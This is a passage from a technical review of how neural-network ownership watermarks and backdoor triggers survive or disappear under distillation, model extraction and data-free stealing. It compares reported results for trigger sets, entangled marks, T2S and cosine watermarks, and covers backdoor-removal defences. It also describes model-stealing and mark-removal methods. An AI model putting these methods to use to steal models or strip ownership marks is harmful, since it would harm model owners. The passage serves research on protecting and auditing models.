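| Trigger | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| logo on ordinary pictures | 82.9% | 0% | 2.0% |
| noise on ordinary pictures | 0.2% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| pictures from another domain, one label | 99.8% | 100% | 95.3% |
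| abstract images | 41% | 35% | 24% |
| ordinary pictures with false labels, large weights emphasised | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| entangled triggers | 99.9% | 75.8% | 52.0% |

Across the 33 teachers on these datasets, 16 students had a success rate of 10% or less and five stayed above 80%. The other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, have many more classes. Students trained on those two lost so much accuracy that Lee and colleagues excluded them from their count of successful removals. When a student hasn't learned the task, its failure to learn the triggers is little evidence that distillation removes the watermark.

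The most durable mark used pictures from another domain, all with the same label. It probably lasted because the distiller's extra queries were also out-of-domain images. A teacher that learns to put one set of such images in a single class may put others there too, so its answers to the queries could have taught the student the same rule.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned a marked traffic-sign model on imitation triggers with random labels to make it unlearn the mark. The mark's success rate stayed at 99.8% when the training data included the foreign pictures that the model had labelled. Without those pictures, it fell to 0%, with no loss of accuracy.

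They also added imitation triggers with random labels to the training data of fresh students. The success rate of the foreign-picture mark then fell from 95% to 9% on CIFAR-10 and from almost 100% to 35% on MNIST, but stayed at 100% on the traffic signs. In one case the additional data made removal less successful, raising the success rate of the noise mark on CIFAR-100 from 46% to 88%.

The results for the abstract images are less dramatic but perhaps more important, because the labels are random and no simple rule connects them. The students kept between 24% and 41% of the prescribed answers, and even 24 matches out of 100 are enough for an owner to recognise a student. Together with the 20% that Shafieinejad and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, this suggests that a random trigger set sometimes leaves a usable trace.

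### Students with another architecture

So far, every hard-label student has had its teacher's architecture. Shafieinejad and colleagues chose this because they expected backdoors to pass more easily between similar models, and they wanted a hard test for the attack. Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes with both the same and different architectures. Their teachers were two versions of ResNet, a standard family of image classifiers. One set of fresh students used the same version as the teacher, and another used DenseNet-121, whose layers are connected differently. All the students learned from the teacher's soft labels on the owner's full set of training images, without the correct labels.

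Seven of the eleven marks disappeared in all four combinations of dataset and student, including the abstract images, the logo, the noise pattern and the pictures from another domain. In this experiment the distiller's queries were all pictures from the teacher's own domain, which again suggests that the mark using pictures from another domain survived in Lee and colleagues' students because of the out-of-domain queries.

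The seven also include the scheme of Uchida and colleagues and two related ones, all of which the owner reads from the network's weights. They fail by definition with a DenseNet student, because the key doesn't fit the shape of its layers. A student with the teacher's architecture has a layer of the right shape, so the owner can try to read the mark, but all three schemes fell below their thresholds there too. The second result is evidence that a student trained on a teacher's answers doesn't acquire the teacher's weight marks.

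The other four schemes gave different results:

| Scheme | CIFAR-10, same architecture | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | ImageNet, same architecture | ImageNet, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled triggers | survived | removed | survived | survived |
| Frontier Stitching | removed | removed | survived | survived |
| Blackmarks | removed | removed | removed | survived |
| DAWN | survived | survived | removed | removed |

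ImageNet contains 1.28 million photographs in a thousand classes. "Survived" here means only that the attack failed, and an attack also fails if the student loses more than five percentage points of accuracy. *SoK* lists Blackmarks in its text among the schemes that withstand a student of the same architecture, but its table of results contradicts this.

With all four schemes, unlike with a set of random pictures with random labels, there is some reason to expect a student trained on ordinary queries to learn about the mark. The entangled scheme trains the network to represent triggers much as it represents ordinary images. Frontier Stitching and Blackmarks slightly alter ordinary pictures to push them towards or across the boundary between classes. DAWN puts false answers directly into the distiller's training data.

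Changing the student's architecture had less effect than changing the kind of mark. On CIFAR-10, a different architecture removed the entangled mark. On ImageNet, it made no difference to that mark, and Blackmarks survived only in the DenseNet student. If survival depended on the student sharing the teacher's architecture, DenseNet students should have lost marks more often on ImageNet too.

Lukas and colleagues needed about one hour to train an unmarked CIFAR-10 model on a single graphics processor and 100 hours to train an ImageNet model, which would cost $43 at the cloud price they quote. Students with the same architecture should take about as long, because they used the same training settings. The data may be harder to obtain, since a successful attack needed at least 20,000 unlabelled images for CIFAR-10 and 500,000 for ImageNet.

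### The graph-network exception

*Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2021) found that almost the whole mark survived distillation. The models were graph neural networks, which take in sets of nodes and the links between them. Some classified whole graphs, such as molecules (where the nodes are atoms) or online discussions, and others classified single nodes, such as papers in a citation network.

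To mark a graph classifier, the owner inserts a small, fully connected cluster of nodes into some graphs and gives those graphs the same target label. The graphs come from the training data or a random generator. To mark a node classifier, the owner sets some of a node's features to a fixed value.

Xu and colleagues then distilled each model into a student with the same architecture, using half of the test data. The success rate of the graph classifiers fell by at most five percentage points, and the node classifiers' rate rose slightly, to about 99%. All the rates remained far above the thresholds, which they had set for a false-positive rate below one in 10,000.

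The shared architecture alone doesn't explain this, because Shafieinejad and colleagues and Lukas and colleagues also used students with the teacher's architecture, and most of their marks disappeared. The data don't explain it either, because a held-out half of the test set is much like the data those students saw. The queries probably didn't contain the trigger by accident. In the molecule dataset, the cluster is about six nodes, all linked to one another, and six atoms in an organic molecule don't bond that way.

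Another possible explanation is that the students started from the marked weights. Xu and colleagues' account of the experiment specifies the student's structure but not its initial weights. Their results do, however, allow a comparison with fine-tuning, which starts from the marked weights by definition. These are the success rates for one type of network, called GIN, with the cluster inserted into training graphs:

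| Dataset | Marked model | After distillation | After fine-tuning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (molecules) | 89.4% | 87.9% | 88.7% | 44.0% |
| COLLAB (scientific collaborations) | 84.5% | 82.7% | 83.0% | 44.5% |
| REDDIT-BINARY (online discussions) | 87.6% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 46.5% |

Distillation and fine-tuning had almost the same effect, even where the rate went up. Across all 18 combinations of dataset, network and type of mark, their results never differed by more than 1.6 percentage points. Freshly initialized students would be unlikely to match fine-tuned copies this closely by chance.

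The students' accuracy also suggests that they may have begun as copies of their teachers. On the online discussions, they were about as accurate as their teachers despite having only about 330 graphs, a quarter as many. Soft labels can help a student learn more from a small dataset, but a copy of the teacher would need hardly any data. Bansal and colleagues also reported high watermark survival after distillation, and their student did begin as a copy of the marked network.

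This evidence is circumstantial. A dense cluster is also a simpler pattern than a thousand random images, and a graph network may pass on a tendency to react to it in ways an image classifier would not. Repeating the experiment with fresh weights, and then with another type of graph network, would distinguish between the explanations. Until then, the result is weak evidence that a trigger set can survive in a fresh student.

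### From small images to larger models

Small image classifiers take little compute to train, so researchers can train dozens of them, compare marked models with unmarked ones, and vary the student's architecture while keeping everything else the same. These experiments show that a fresh student can lose a trigger set completely while keeping nearly all of the teacher's accuracy, but that this depends on the trigger, the queries and the labels.

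An owner can't use these experiments to predict how often a mark would survive in a much larger model. Even moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet changed the outcome for two of the eleven schemes that Lukas and colleagues tested with students of the same architecture, and for four of the eleven with DenseNet students. Lukas and colleagues found that removal was generally harder on ImageNet, but the outcomes changed in both directions, so we can't assume that marks last better or worse in bigger models.

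The distillers in these experiments also had unusually good access to data. Lukas and colleagues gave theirs every image the owner had trained on, and Shafieinejad and colleagues gave theirs half of the same collection or an overlapping set. Someone who copies a commercial model through an API will rarely have such data. Lee and colleagues' distiller had less data, and the students were too inaccurate to be useful on the datasets with many classes.

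Finally, training a student from scratch is practical when it takes an hour, but someone distilling a large language model would normally start from a public model. These experiments provide little evidence about what such a student will inherit, especially if the owner built the teacher on the same public model.

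## Experiments with synthetic and off-topic queries

In data-free distillation, someone without images like the owner's distils a classifier using artificial images or photographs of something else. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes this as the most challenging setting for a thief. Ordinary trigger sets have also survived best in this setting. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) uses a similar approach for language models, with prompts that ask for number sequences, to test whether a backdoor passes to a student.

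### Searching for disagreement

The usual method trains two networks together. One is the student, and the other is a generator, which turns random numbers into images. The distiller gives a batch of these images to the teacher and trains the student to match the answers. The distiller then adjusts the generator so that its images produce larger differences between teacher and student, and trains the student on the new images. These two steps alternate thousands of times. In symbols, the aim is

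min_S max_G E_z ‖T(G(z)) − S(G(z))‖

where *z* stands for the random numbers, *G* for the generator, and *T* and *S* for the outputs of teacher and student. Once the student has learned one kind of image, the disagreement is larger elsewhere, so the generator's images change. Eventually the student should match the teacher over much of the input space, including on real photographs that it has never seen.

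In *DHBE*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) updated the student three times for every generator update and repeated this cycle 15,000 times, using 128 new images for each update. The student therefore trained on about 5.8 million images, and the whole procedure took six hours on one graphics processor.

To adjust the generator, the distiller has to know how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed slightly. The disagreement depends on the teacher's answers, so this gradient runs through the teacher. Someone who holds the weights can compute it exactly. An API doesn't provide it, so two early extraction methods, MAZE and DFME, estimate it with extra queries. They compare the answers for an image *x* and a slightly altered copy:

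(f(x + εu) − f(x)) / ε

Here *f* is the disagreement, *u* is the direction of the alteration and ε is its size. The distiller learns something about the gradient if it sees the teacher's probability for "truck" rise from 60% to 60.2%, but almost nothing if the API returns only the word "truck" both times.

Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, avoided the estimates by training two students. Their generator produces images on which the students disagree, which requires gradients only through the distiller's own networks. When two students disagree, at least one of them must differ from the teacher, so the image is useful for training. This saves the two queries in every seven that DFME spends on estimates. It also copes better with hard labels, as these student accuracies after 20 million queries show:

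| Teacher | Method | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 95.5% accurate | DFME | 88.1% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 95.5% accurate | two students | 91.3% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 78.0% accurate | DFME | 26.5% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 78.0% accurate | two students | 45.3% | 9.8% |

A thief without real test images also has trouble knowing when to stop, because they can't see the swings in the student's accuracy during training. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, tracked a student trained on hard labels from a CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy was 51% after 7.4 million queries and 74% after 8.8 million. It swung because the generator's images kept changing and the student partly forgot earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the swings by training the generator to keep some features of its images constant between rounds.

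### Why a trigger is a point of disagreement

Suppose a marked teacher labels any picture with a small grid in the corner "truck". A student that has learned to recognise cats, but not the mark, will still label a cat with the grid "cat". If the teacher gives "truck" a probability of 100% for that picture and the student gives it 1%, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of their disagreement, is ln 100, or about 4.6. For the same cat without the grid, if the teacher gives "cat" 100% and the student gives it 90%, the divergence is only about 0.1. Training a generator to maximise disagreement therefore strongly favours drawing the grid, and once the generator does so, the student learns the mark from the teacher's answers.

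*Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument formally. It resembles the linear example, where one query off the first axis was enough to reveal the second weight. But the argument shows only that the generator would benefit from finding the trigger. The generator improves in small steps, and a pattern close to the trigger may not change the teacher's answer enough to guide it further. Hong and colleagues therefore conclude only that the generator has a nonzero chance of producing something close to the trigger.

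Whether the generator is rewarded for drawing the trigger also depends on the method. If a method uses two students and no gradient through the teacher, neither student has learned the trigger at first. Both classify the cat with the grid as a cat, and because they agree, the generator gets no reward for drawing the grid. Such methods might therefore pass on fewer watermarks, but neither Beetham and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested this.

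### Ten triggers and four kinds of queries

Hong and colleagues wanted to protect users who download a model with a malicious backdoor. A trigger-set watermark of the kind that gives every trigger the same label works in the same way, so their results apply to it too. They trained ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different trigger, and distilled each one into a student half as wide. All the students learned from soft labels, but on four kinds of queries:

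- 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures without triggers
- images from a generator that maximises disagreement, a method called ZSKT
- images from CMI, a similar method with extra terms in the objective that make the images look more realistic
- 10,000 small patches cut from a single large photograph

With ordinary pictures, almost nothing of the triggers reached the students. With each of the three data-free methods, between three and eight of the ten triggers passed on with a success rate above 90%. These are the figures for ordinary pictures and for ZSKT:

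| Trigger | Success with ordinary pictures | Success with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| grid in a corner | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| 3×3 square, optimised to excite chosen neurons | 1.7% | 96.8% |
| noise-like watermark, optimised the same way | 11.1% | 93.9% |
| pattern blended into the whole picture | 4.3% | 74.4% |
| 8×8 square, optimised | 17.8% | 57.2% |
| plain square in a corner | 9.1% | 37.8% |
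| trigger added without changing any labels | 2.1% | 17.5% |
| "invisible" trigger that alters few pixels | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| "invisible" trigger of faint changes | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| faint waves across the picture | 0% | 0% |

The 17.8% for the 8×8 square may come from ordinary errors rather than the watermark. The square covers a sixteenth of the picture, and a student that is only 73% accurate could easily misclassify what remains.

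Better learning of the main task doesn't explain the difference between the columns. Students trained on generated images reached 72% to 83% accuracy, and those trained on ordinary pictures reached 69% to 79%. For the corner grid, the student with the mark was less accurate than the other, at 72% compared with 75%.

Hong and colleagues noticed that the triggers that failed to transfer tend to spread over the picture instead of occupying a small region. Spread alone can't explain the failures, because the blended pattern also covers the whole picture and had a success rate of 74%. On traffic signs, all the triggers they tested, including the spread-out ones, transferred through ZSKT. Hong and colleagues suspect that the simpler signs leave more of the network's capacity free for trigger features.

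The teacher also matters: when a 40-layer teacher replaced the 16-layer one, the success of the corner grid fell from 96.9% to 4.6%, although the student became more accurate, at 84%. This comparison involves only one pair of teachers and might not hold for others. In a different test, which distilled a larger network trained on photographs of public figures, 88.6% of the noise-like trigger's effect reached the student, but only after 10,000 passes of training.

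The results with patches from a single photograph are hard to explain with the disagreement theory. Nobody optimised the patches to find differences between teacher and student, and none contained a trigger, yet the corner grid transferred at 99.6% and the noise-like trigger at 100%. The mark must have come through the teacher's answers to trigger-free pictures. Hong and colleagues suggest that some unfamiliar pictures excite the same neurons as the trigger. To check this, they trained a simple classifier to recognise whether a picture contained the trigger from the teacher's outputs alone. The classifier flagged three to four times as many patches for the noise-like trigger as for the "invisible" few-pixel trigger, which had not transferred.

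The same test gave no clear result for generated images, so it is still unclear whether generators recreate the triggers or produce unfamiliar images that work the way the patches do. Lee and colleagues' results fit the second possibility, since their most durable mark survived when the distiller's queries included pictures from an unrelated dataset.

### The same mark under three kinds of extraction

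*T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five watermarking schemes under extraction with real and generated queries. The first uses a plain trigger set of ordinary pictures with an added pattern and a single false label. The second uses the entangled triggers that Lukas and colleagues also tested. The other three, two versions of SSW and the paper's own method, T2S, prepare the watermark using a simulated extraction attack.

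For the two tests with real queries, the distiller sent 50,000 pictures from the teacher's own training data and received either soft or hard labels. For the third test, DFME sent 20 million generated images. The students had the same architecture as the teacher. The table gives the average watermark success rate over five trials:

| Scheme | CIFAR-10, soft | CIFAR-10, hard | CIFAR-10, data-free | CIFAR-100, soft | CIFAR-100, hard | CIFAR-100, data-free |
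|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain trigger set | 1.2% | 0% | 84.8% | 34.7% | 0% | 72.0% |
| entangled triggers | 15.0% | 0.6% | 87.4% | 50.8% | 3.6% | 75.4% |
| SSW, from a trained model | 65.3% | 21.6% | 100% | 91.2% | 15.4% | 100% |
| SSW, from scratch | 89.6% | 72.4% | 100% | 92.7% | 34.8% | 100% |
| T2S | 99.9% | 97.6% | 100% | 95.4% | 68.7% | 100% |

The plain trigger-set watermark disappeared almost completely from CIFAR-10 students trained on real images but mostly survived in those trained on generated images. An owner could easily recognise the second group, because unmarked models gave the prescribed answer to only 0.1% of these triggers.

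This comparison doesn't isolate the type of query, though. DFME also sent 400 times as many queries, and its CIFAR-10 student matched the teacher's accuracy of 89.3%, whereas the student trained on soft labels for real pictures reached 85.9%. A closer copy might keep more of the mark whatever the query type. Hong and colleagues provide a better control, because they used 10,000 patches and 10,000 ordinary pictures. Only the patches passed on the triggers, so the type of query matters even when the number of different images is the same. However, the patch students trained for more passes, 500 compared with 170.

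*DeepTracer* lists data-free stealing among the stronger attacks that degrade earlier watermarks, which appears to contradict Mei and colleagues. The two claims are partly compatible, because a fall from 100% to 85% is also a degradation. Data-free methods also choose their images differently, so a result for DFME may not hold for a method with no gradient through the teacher.

On harder datasets, data-free extraction preserved the mark better than the model's usefulness. These are the accuracies of students whose teachers had the plain trigger set:

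| Dataset | Marked teacher | Student, real pictures, soft labels | Student, real pictures, hard labels | Student, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 85.9% | 81.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.3% | 65.1% | 58.8% | 33.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | 49.8% | 48.0% | 36.1% | 11.8% |

The last student still gave the prescribed answer to 65% of the triggers, but the triggers all share a label, so it may simply predict that class too often. Distilling a student in the same way from an unmarked teacher would test this. The mark matters little to the owner here, because this student's accuracy is only 12% and few thieves would want it. Predicting one class too often is an unlikely explanation on CIFAR-10, where the student classifies 89% of ordinary pictures correctly.

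### Tuning a mark against a simulated thief

T2S stands for "Tuning to Survive". The owner first trains a marked model in the usual way, and an unmarked model to simulate a thief. The simulated thief takes a distillation step on the marked model's answers to ordinary pictures. The owner then tests the simulated thief on the triggers and changes the marked model so that the thief would have done better on them. These steps alternate for a few passes over the data.

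If θ_T are the weights of the marked model and θ_S those of the simulated thief, the owner's update is

θ_T ← θ_T − μ (∂L_WM/∂θ_T + α ∂L_task/∂θ_T)

L_task is the marked model's loss on the ordinary task, μ is the learning rate, and α sets how much the task counts. L_WM is the simulated thief's loss on the triggers, so it depends on the marked model only through what the thief has learned:

∂L_WM/∂θ_T = (∂L_WM/∂θ_S) · (∂θ_S/∂θ_T)

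The last factor describes how the thief's weights would have changed if the marked model had been slightly different. SSW uses a simulated thief less directly. It adjusts the trigger images until the thief responds to them, then trains the marked model on the adjusted images. T2S can keep the images fixed and change the model's ordinary answers instead.

The default triggers in T2S are 500 pictures with a pattern that the owner optimised to contain typical features of one class. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a truck pattern labelled "frog". Without the tuning, 3.7% of this mark reached a student trained on soft labels, compared with 99.9% with it. The tuning also raised the rate from 52% to 94% for triggers from another domain, and from 31% to almost 100% for triggers that combine pictures of two classes. The improvement therefore comes mainly from the tuning and not from a special trigger.

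T2S has the same purpose as Yang and colleagues' ingrain method, but on CIFAR-10 it preserved far more of the watermark and lowered the teacher's accuracy only from 90.0% to 89.5%. The comparison favors T2S somewhat, because its single rule for all triggers is easier to pass on than ingrain's random labels, and because its students had the same architecture as the teacher. Still, the 97.6% result with hard labels shows that a student can learn a trigger set even from just the teacher's top answers to ordinary pictures.

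Mei and colleagues then changed the students' architecture. The mark had been tuned against a simulated thief with the same architecture as the teacher, so it might have failed elsewhere. ResNet-18 and WRN-16-4 are convolutional networks, ViT-s is a transformer, and MobileViT-s combines the two designs. All the students learned from soft labels on real pictures:

| Student | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 teacher: accuracy | CIFAR-10: mark | Tiny-ImageNet, MobileViT-s teacher: accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet: mark |
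|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.9% | 99.9% | 53.5% | 96.6% |
| WRN-16-4 | 89.0% | 100% | 51.5% | 89.9% |
| ViT-s | 70.8% | 80.5% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| MobileViT-s | 83.0% | 85.2% | 48.5% | 93.9% |

The transformer that learned CIFAR-10 least well had the lowest rate, but it still kept four fifths of the watermark. A shared architecture helps at most a little here.

Unrelated queries didn't remove the mark either. A CIFAR-10 model distilled with pictures from three other datasets passed on at least 99.8% of it. For a CIFAR-100 model, the rate was 95.4% with pictures like those it was trained on and 98.5% with pictures from Tiny-ImageNet. Mei and colleagues suggest that learning the task competes less with learning the mark when the pictures are unfamiliar.

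The watermark survived a second round of distillation, which a thief might try in order to remove it. Mei and colleagues distilled the stolen model again with both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and the second student still gave at least 96.7% of the prescribed answers. The first student's ordinary answers were evidently enough to pass on the watermark, even though nobody had tuned that student.

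More of the mark was lost when the distiller also used correct labels. A smaller network, MobileNet-v2, trained on both the teacher's soft labels and the correct labels for the training data, kept 74% of the mark on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 19 points. The architecture also changed, but the correct labels probably account for much of the loss, since another convolutional student, WRN-16-4, kept the whole mark when trained without them. A distiller who has correct labels for all the training data also needs the teacher less.

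The tuning requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one pass with small batches took about seven minutes and used about 4.9 gigabytes. Mei and colleagues recommend the method for models of moderate size, such as those that run on phones or industrial devices, and did not test it on much larger ones.

### A watermark from one photograph

Off-topic pictures can also help an owner who has no training data, such as a company marking a model on a client's behalf. In *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023) used one photograph of a busy street as the secret key. They made many patches by cropping, rotating and recolouring it, then added a trigger to a tenth of them and trained the model to give all the triggered patches the same label. They trained it to keep its original answers on the other patches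 so that it wouldn't forget its task.

During the first part of this training, they also moved each layer's weights in the most damaging direction they could find, by up to 5% or 10% of the layer's size, and trained the mark to survive the change. Bansal and colleagues' certified method does something similar with random noise.

Yu and colleagues then distilled the marked models into students trained from scratch. The distiller received soft labels for small pictures from ImageNet, which were off-topic for all three tasks. The table gives the mark's success rate on the patches, with GTSRB again standing for the traffic signs:

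| Task and trigger | Mark in teacher | Mark in student | Unmarked model | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise-like watermark | 95.7% | 95.5% | 4.9% | 91.0% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8×8 square | 94.2% | 90.5% | 4.8% | 91.8% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8×8 square | 87.6% | 70.4% | 0.01% | 69.8% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100, few-pixel trigger | 58.3% | 6.2% | 0.02% | 69.5% | 52.0% |
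| GTSRB, smooth pattern | 94.4% | 94.2% | 1.5% | 91.5% | 65.8% |
| GTSRB, noise-like watermark | 75.1% | 76.7% | 2.2% | 90.9% | 63.8% |

Five of the six watermarks survived largely intact. To get this durability, the owner gives up two to three percentage points of accuracy. The thief's model loses another six or seven points on CIFAR-10 and more than 25 on traffic signs.

The few-pixel trigger on CIFAR-100 is a harder case. Yu and colleagues still count it as detected, because its success rate is 6.2% on the student and only 0.02% on the unmarked model, and because a t-test finds that the student's outputs differ from an unmarked model's. The t-test is weak evidence, since two models trained independently will usually differ too. The gap in success rates is more convincing, although the unmarked model was 20 points more accurate than the student and therefore less likely to give the target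 label by mistake.

The choice of queries probably helped these marks, because the owner had placed them on off-topic pictures and the distiller's queries were off-topic too. Hong and colleagues also tested the noise-like watermark, which transferred at 100% through photograph patches but at only 11% through ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Yu and colleagues did not distil their models with ordinary pictures from the task, which would have been a harder test.

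### Filtering out the triggers

People who use data-free distillation for legitimate compression need a defence against any backdoors it passes on, and the same defence can remove an owner's watermark. Hong and colleagues proposed one called ABD, which gives less influence to queries that seem to depend on a hidden shortcut in the teacher. Late in training, it can also make the student less sensitive to small added patterns. With ZSKT, ABD lowered the success rate of the corner grid from 96.9% to 0.7% and that of the noise-like watermark from 93.9% to 22.5%. The highest remaining success rate among the ten triggers was 33.3%.

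The students lost six percentage points of accuracy on average, and sometimes much more. For the trigger of faint changes, which hadn't transferred in the first place, accuracy fell from 82% to 71%. With patches from a single photograph, removing most of the noise-like watermark lowered accuracy by 20 points. Hong and colleagues explain that, without real data, it is hard to distinguish features the task needs from features of the backdoor. They also acknowledge that the method could remove ownership marks.

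DHBE, the method of Yan and colleagues, also combines a disagreement search with training against small patterns. Without the second part, distillation passed on triggers with an average success rate of 50% and a maximum of 98%. With it, the average over nine CIFAR-10 models was 1.6%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. On a small version of ImageNet, a harder dataset, it fell by two to four points.

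The trade-off is smaller because the student in DHBE begins as a copy of the marked teacher, so it already knows the task and only has to lose the trigger. An API user could not create such a student. ABD trains a new network, but its filter also requires access to the teacher's weights. Both methods are therefore more relevant to laundering than to extraction. Yan and colleagues also designed theirs for triggers that change the picture only slightly, while an owner's triggers may change it more. Neither group tested a mark that an owner had tuned to survive distillation.

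## Experiments with marks placed in the outputs a student copies

A standard trigger set often disappears in distillation because the teacher's ordinary answers contain too little information about it. Entangled watermarks and DeepTracer address this by making the trigger answers depend on the same features as the ordinary ones, which is also the aim of ingrain and T2S. The cosine watermark and TwinMark drop the triggers and put the mark in the ordinary answers, so a student that copies those answers closely enough also copies the mark.

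### Entangled watermarks

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, recorded which units of a small marked digit classifier responded to different images. Ordinary digits activated one set of units, and digits with a small white square in the corner activated a smaller, largely different set. They concluded that the network had roughly split in two, and that a student trained on ordinary digits copies only the part that handles those digits.

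Their remedy is to train the network to represent both kinds of image alike. The owner takes pictures of one class, adds a pattern and labels them as another class, for instance 1s with a square labelled "9". A quantity called the soft nearest neighbour loss then measures how well the network separates these triggers from real 9s:

SNN = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

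Here xᵢ is a layer's response to input *i*. The upper sum runs over the other inputs *j* in the same group (triggers or real 9s), and the lower one over all other inputs *k*. *T* sets how quickly a neighbour's weight declines with distance. The fraction is therefore the share of an input's close neighbours that belong to its own group. If the groups form separate clusters, the share is nearly 1 and SNN is nearly 0. If two groups of equal size mix completely, the share is about one half and SNN is about 0.69. The owner wants them to mix, so the training objective rewards a high value in each layer *l*:

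L = L_CE − κ Σ_l SNN_l

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, and κ sets the weight given to the mixing. The network still has to distinguish triggers and real 9s from other digits, but it must use features that the triggers and real 9s share.

In the extraction tests, the distiller knew the teacher's architecture and had all of its training images, which the teacher labelled again. The table gives success rates after subtracting the rate for unmarked models:

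| Dataset | Entangled mark in teacher | Entangled mark in student | Ordinary trigger mark in student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 87.8% | 58.1% | 9.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 94.2% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 96.5% | 41.7% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.7% | 18.7% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.9% | 21.6% | 8.3% |

Entangling lowered the teachers' accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by about three points in the worst case. It worked less well on ResNets, whose layers pass their input straight on to the output, and on tasks with many classes. On CIFAR-10, the teacher produced only about a quarter of the prescribed answers, so most of the mark was missing before distillation began.

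Jia and colleagues calculated that an owner could claim any of these students with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. They assumed that an unmarked model matches at the chance rate, 10% with ten classes. The owner then needs just under 100 queries for a student with a success rate of 18.7%, and 30 for one above 23%. Thirty was the smallest sample for which they trusted their test.

The test's 95% confidence level is a modest standard of proof, since it may flag one innocent model in 20. The test also treats the queries as independent, although all the triggers have the same label. With the correlation of 0.1 from the earlier example, 19 matches in 100 would be less than one standard deviation above chance. In these experiments, unmarked models often matched far less than chance, which helps the owner, but an owner would have to measure that on several such models.

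An example in the same paper also casts some doubt on the explanation. The task is to answer "yes" when x₁ + x₂ > 1, for inputs between 0 and 1, and the mark is to answer "yes" whenever x₂ = −1. The teacher's score is

R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

where *R* replaces negative numbers with zero. For ordinary inputs this equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, as it should, and for the trigger it equals x₁, which is never negative. The unit R(x₂ + 2) takes part in both tasks. Yet a student trained on ordinary inputs learned the score 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1 for them, and its score on the trigger was at most −0.04, a "no". Sharing a unit was therefore not enough to make the ordinary answers reveal the trigger answer, and overlapping clusters are at best indirect evidence that they do.

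### Triggers made of ordinary pictures

*DeepTracer*, from November 2025, builds its triggers from ordinary pictures. The owner picks four classes that lie far apart in the network's representation, shrinks one picture from each to a quarter of its size and joins the four into one. All triggers get the same label, the class to which an unmarked model gives them the lowest probability. During training, an extra loss draws together the network's outputs for triggers and for ordinary pictures of that class, and pushes the outputs for other classes away. Finally, the owner simulates a theft and keeps the 2,000 triggers for which the simulated student gives the prescribed label with the highest confidence.

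In one test on CIFAR-10, students gave the prescribed answer to 82% of the triggers with neither the extra loss nor the selection. The loss raised this to 95%, and the selection raised it to 99%. Most of the durability therefore seems to come from composing the triggers from ordinary pictures.

To test other architectures, the distiller queried a CIFAR-10 teacher, a small network in the style of VGG, with CIFAR-10 pictures and received soft labels. The teacher was 85.7% accurate:

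| Student | Accuracy | Watermark success rate |
|---|---|---|
| same architecture | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| AlexNet | 83.3% | 71.5% |
| VGG16 | 82.1% | 58.5% |
| ResNet18 | 81.2% | 51.7% |
| DenseNet161 | 83.3% | 42.3% |

All these rates are above *DeepTracer*'s 20% threshold, but the rate halves between the first student and the last while accuracy hardly changes. A different architecture can evidently weaken a mark even when the student learns the task equally well.

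The loss almost disappeared when the queries were pictures from TinyImageNet. The DenseNet161 student kept 99.7% of the mark, and a student with the teacher's own architecture kept 99.9%. In another CIFAR-10 test, with queries from a public pool of pictures, the same mark survived at 75% in a student that also received only the top answer. Off-topic queries helped this mark much as they helped the trigger sets of Lee and colleagues and of Hong and colleagues, even though its own triggers are made entirely from on-topic material. *DeepTracer* suggests that varied pictures make it easier for a student to learn triggers that combine several classes.

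### A wave in the probabilities

A distiller can also query several models and average their answers, a method called ensemble distillation. If one marked model labels a trigger "frog" and seven others label it "truck", the average favors "truck" and the mark is lost. Charette, Chu and colleagues (2022) designed a mark for this situation in *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation*. They add a faint wave to the teacher's probabilities. Averaging shrinks the wave but does not cancel it.

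The secret key consists of a target class, a frequency *f* and a random direction *v* with one entry for each input value. For every input *x*, the owner multiplies each value by the matching entry of *v* and adds up the results, which gives a single number p = v·x. If *q* is the ordinary probability of the target class, the teacher returns

q̂ = (q + ε(1 + cos(f·p))) / (1 + 2ε)

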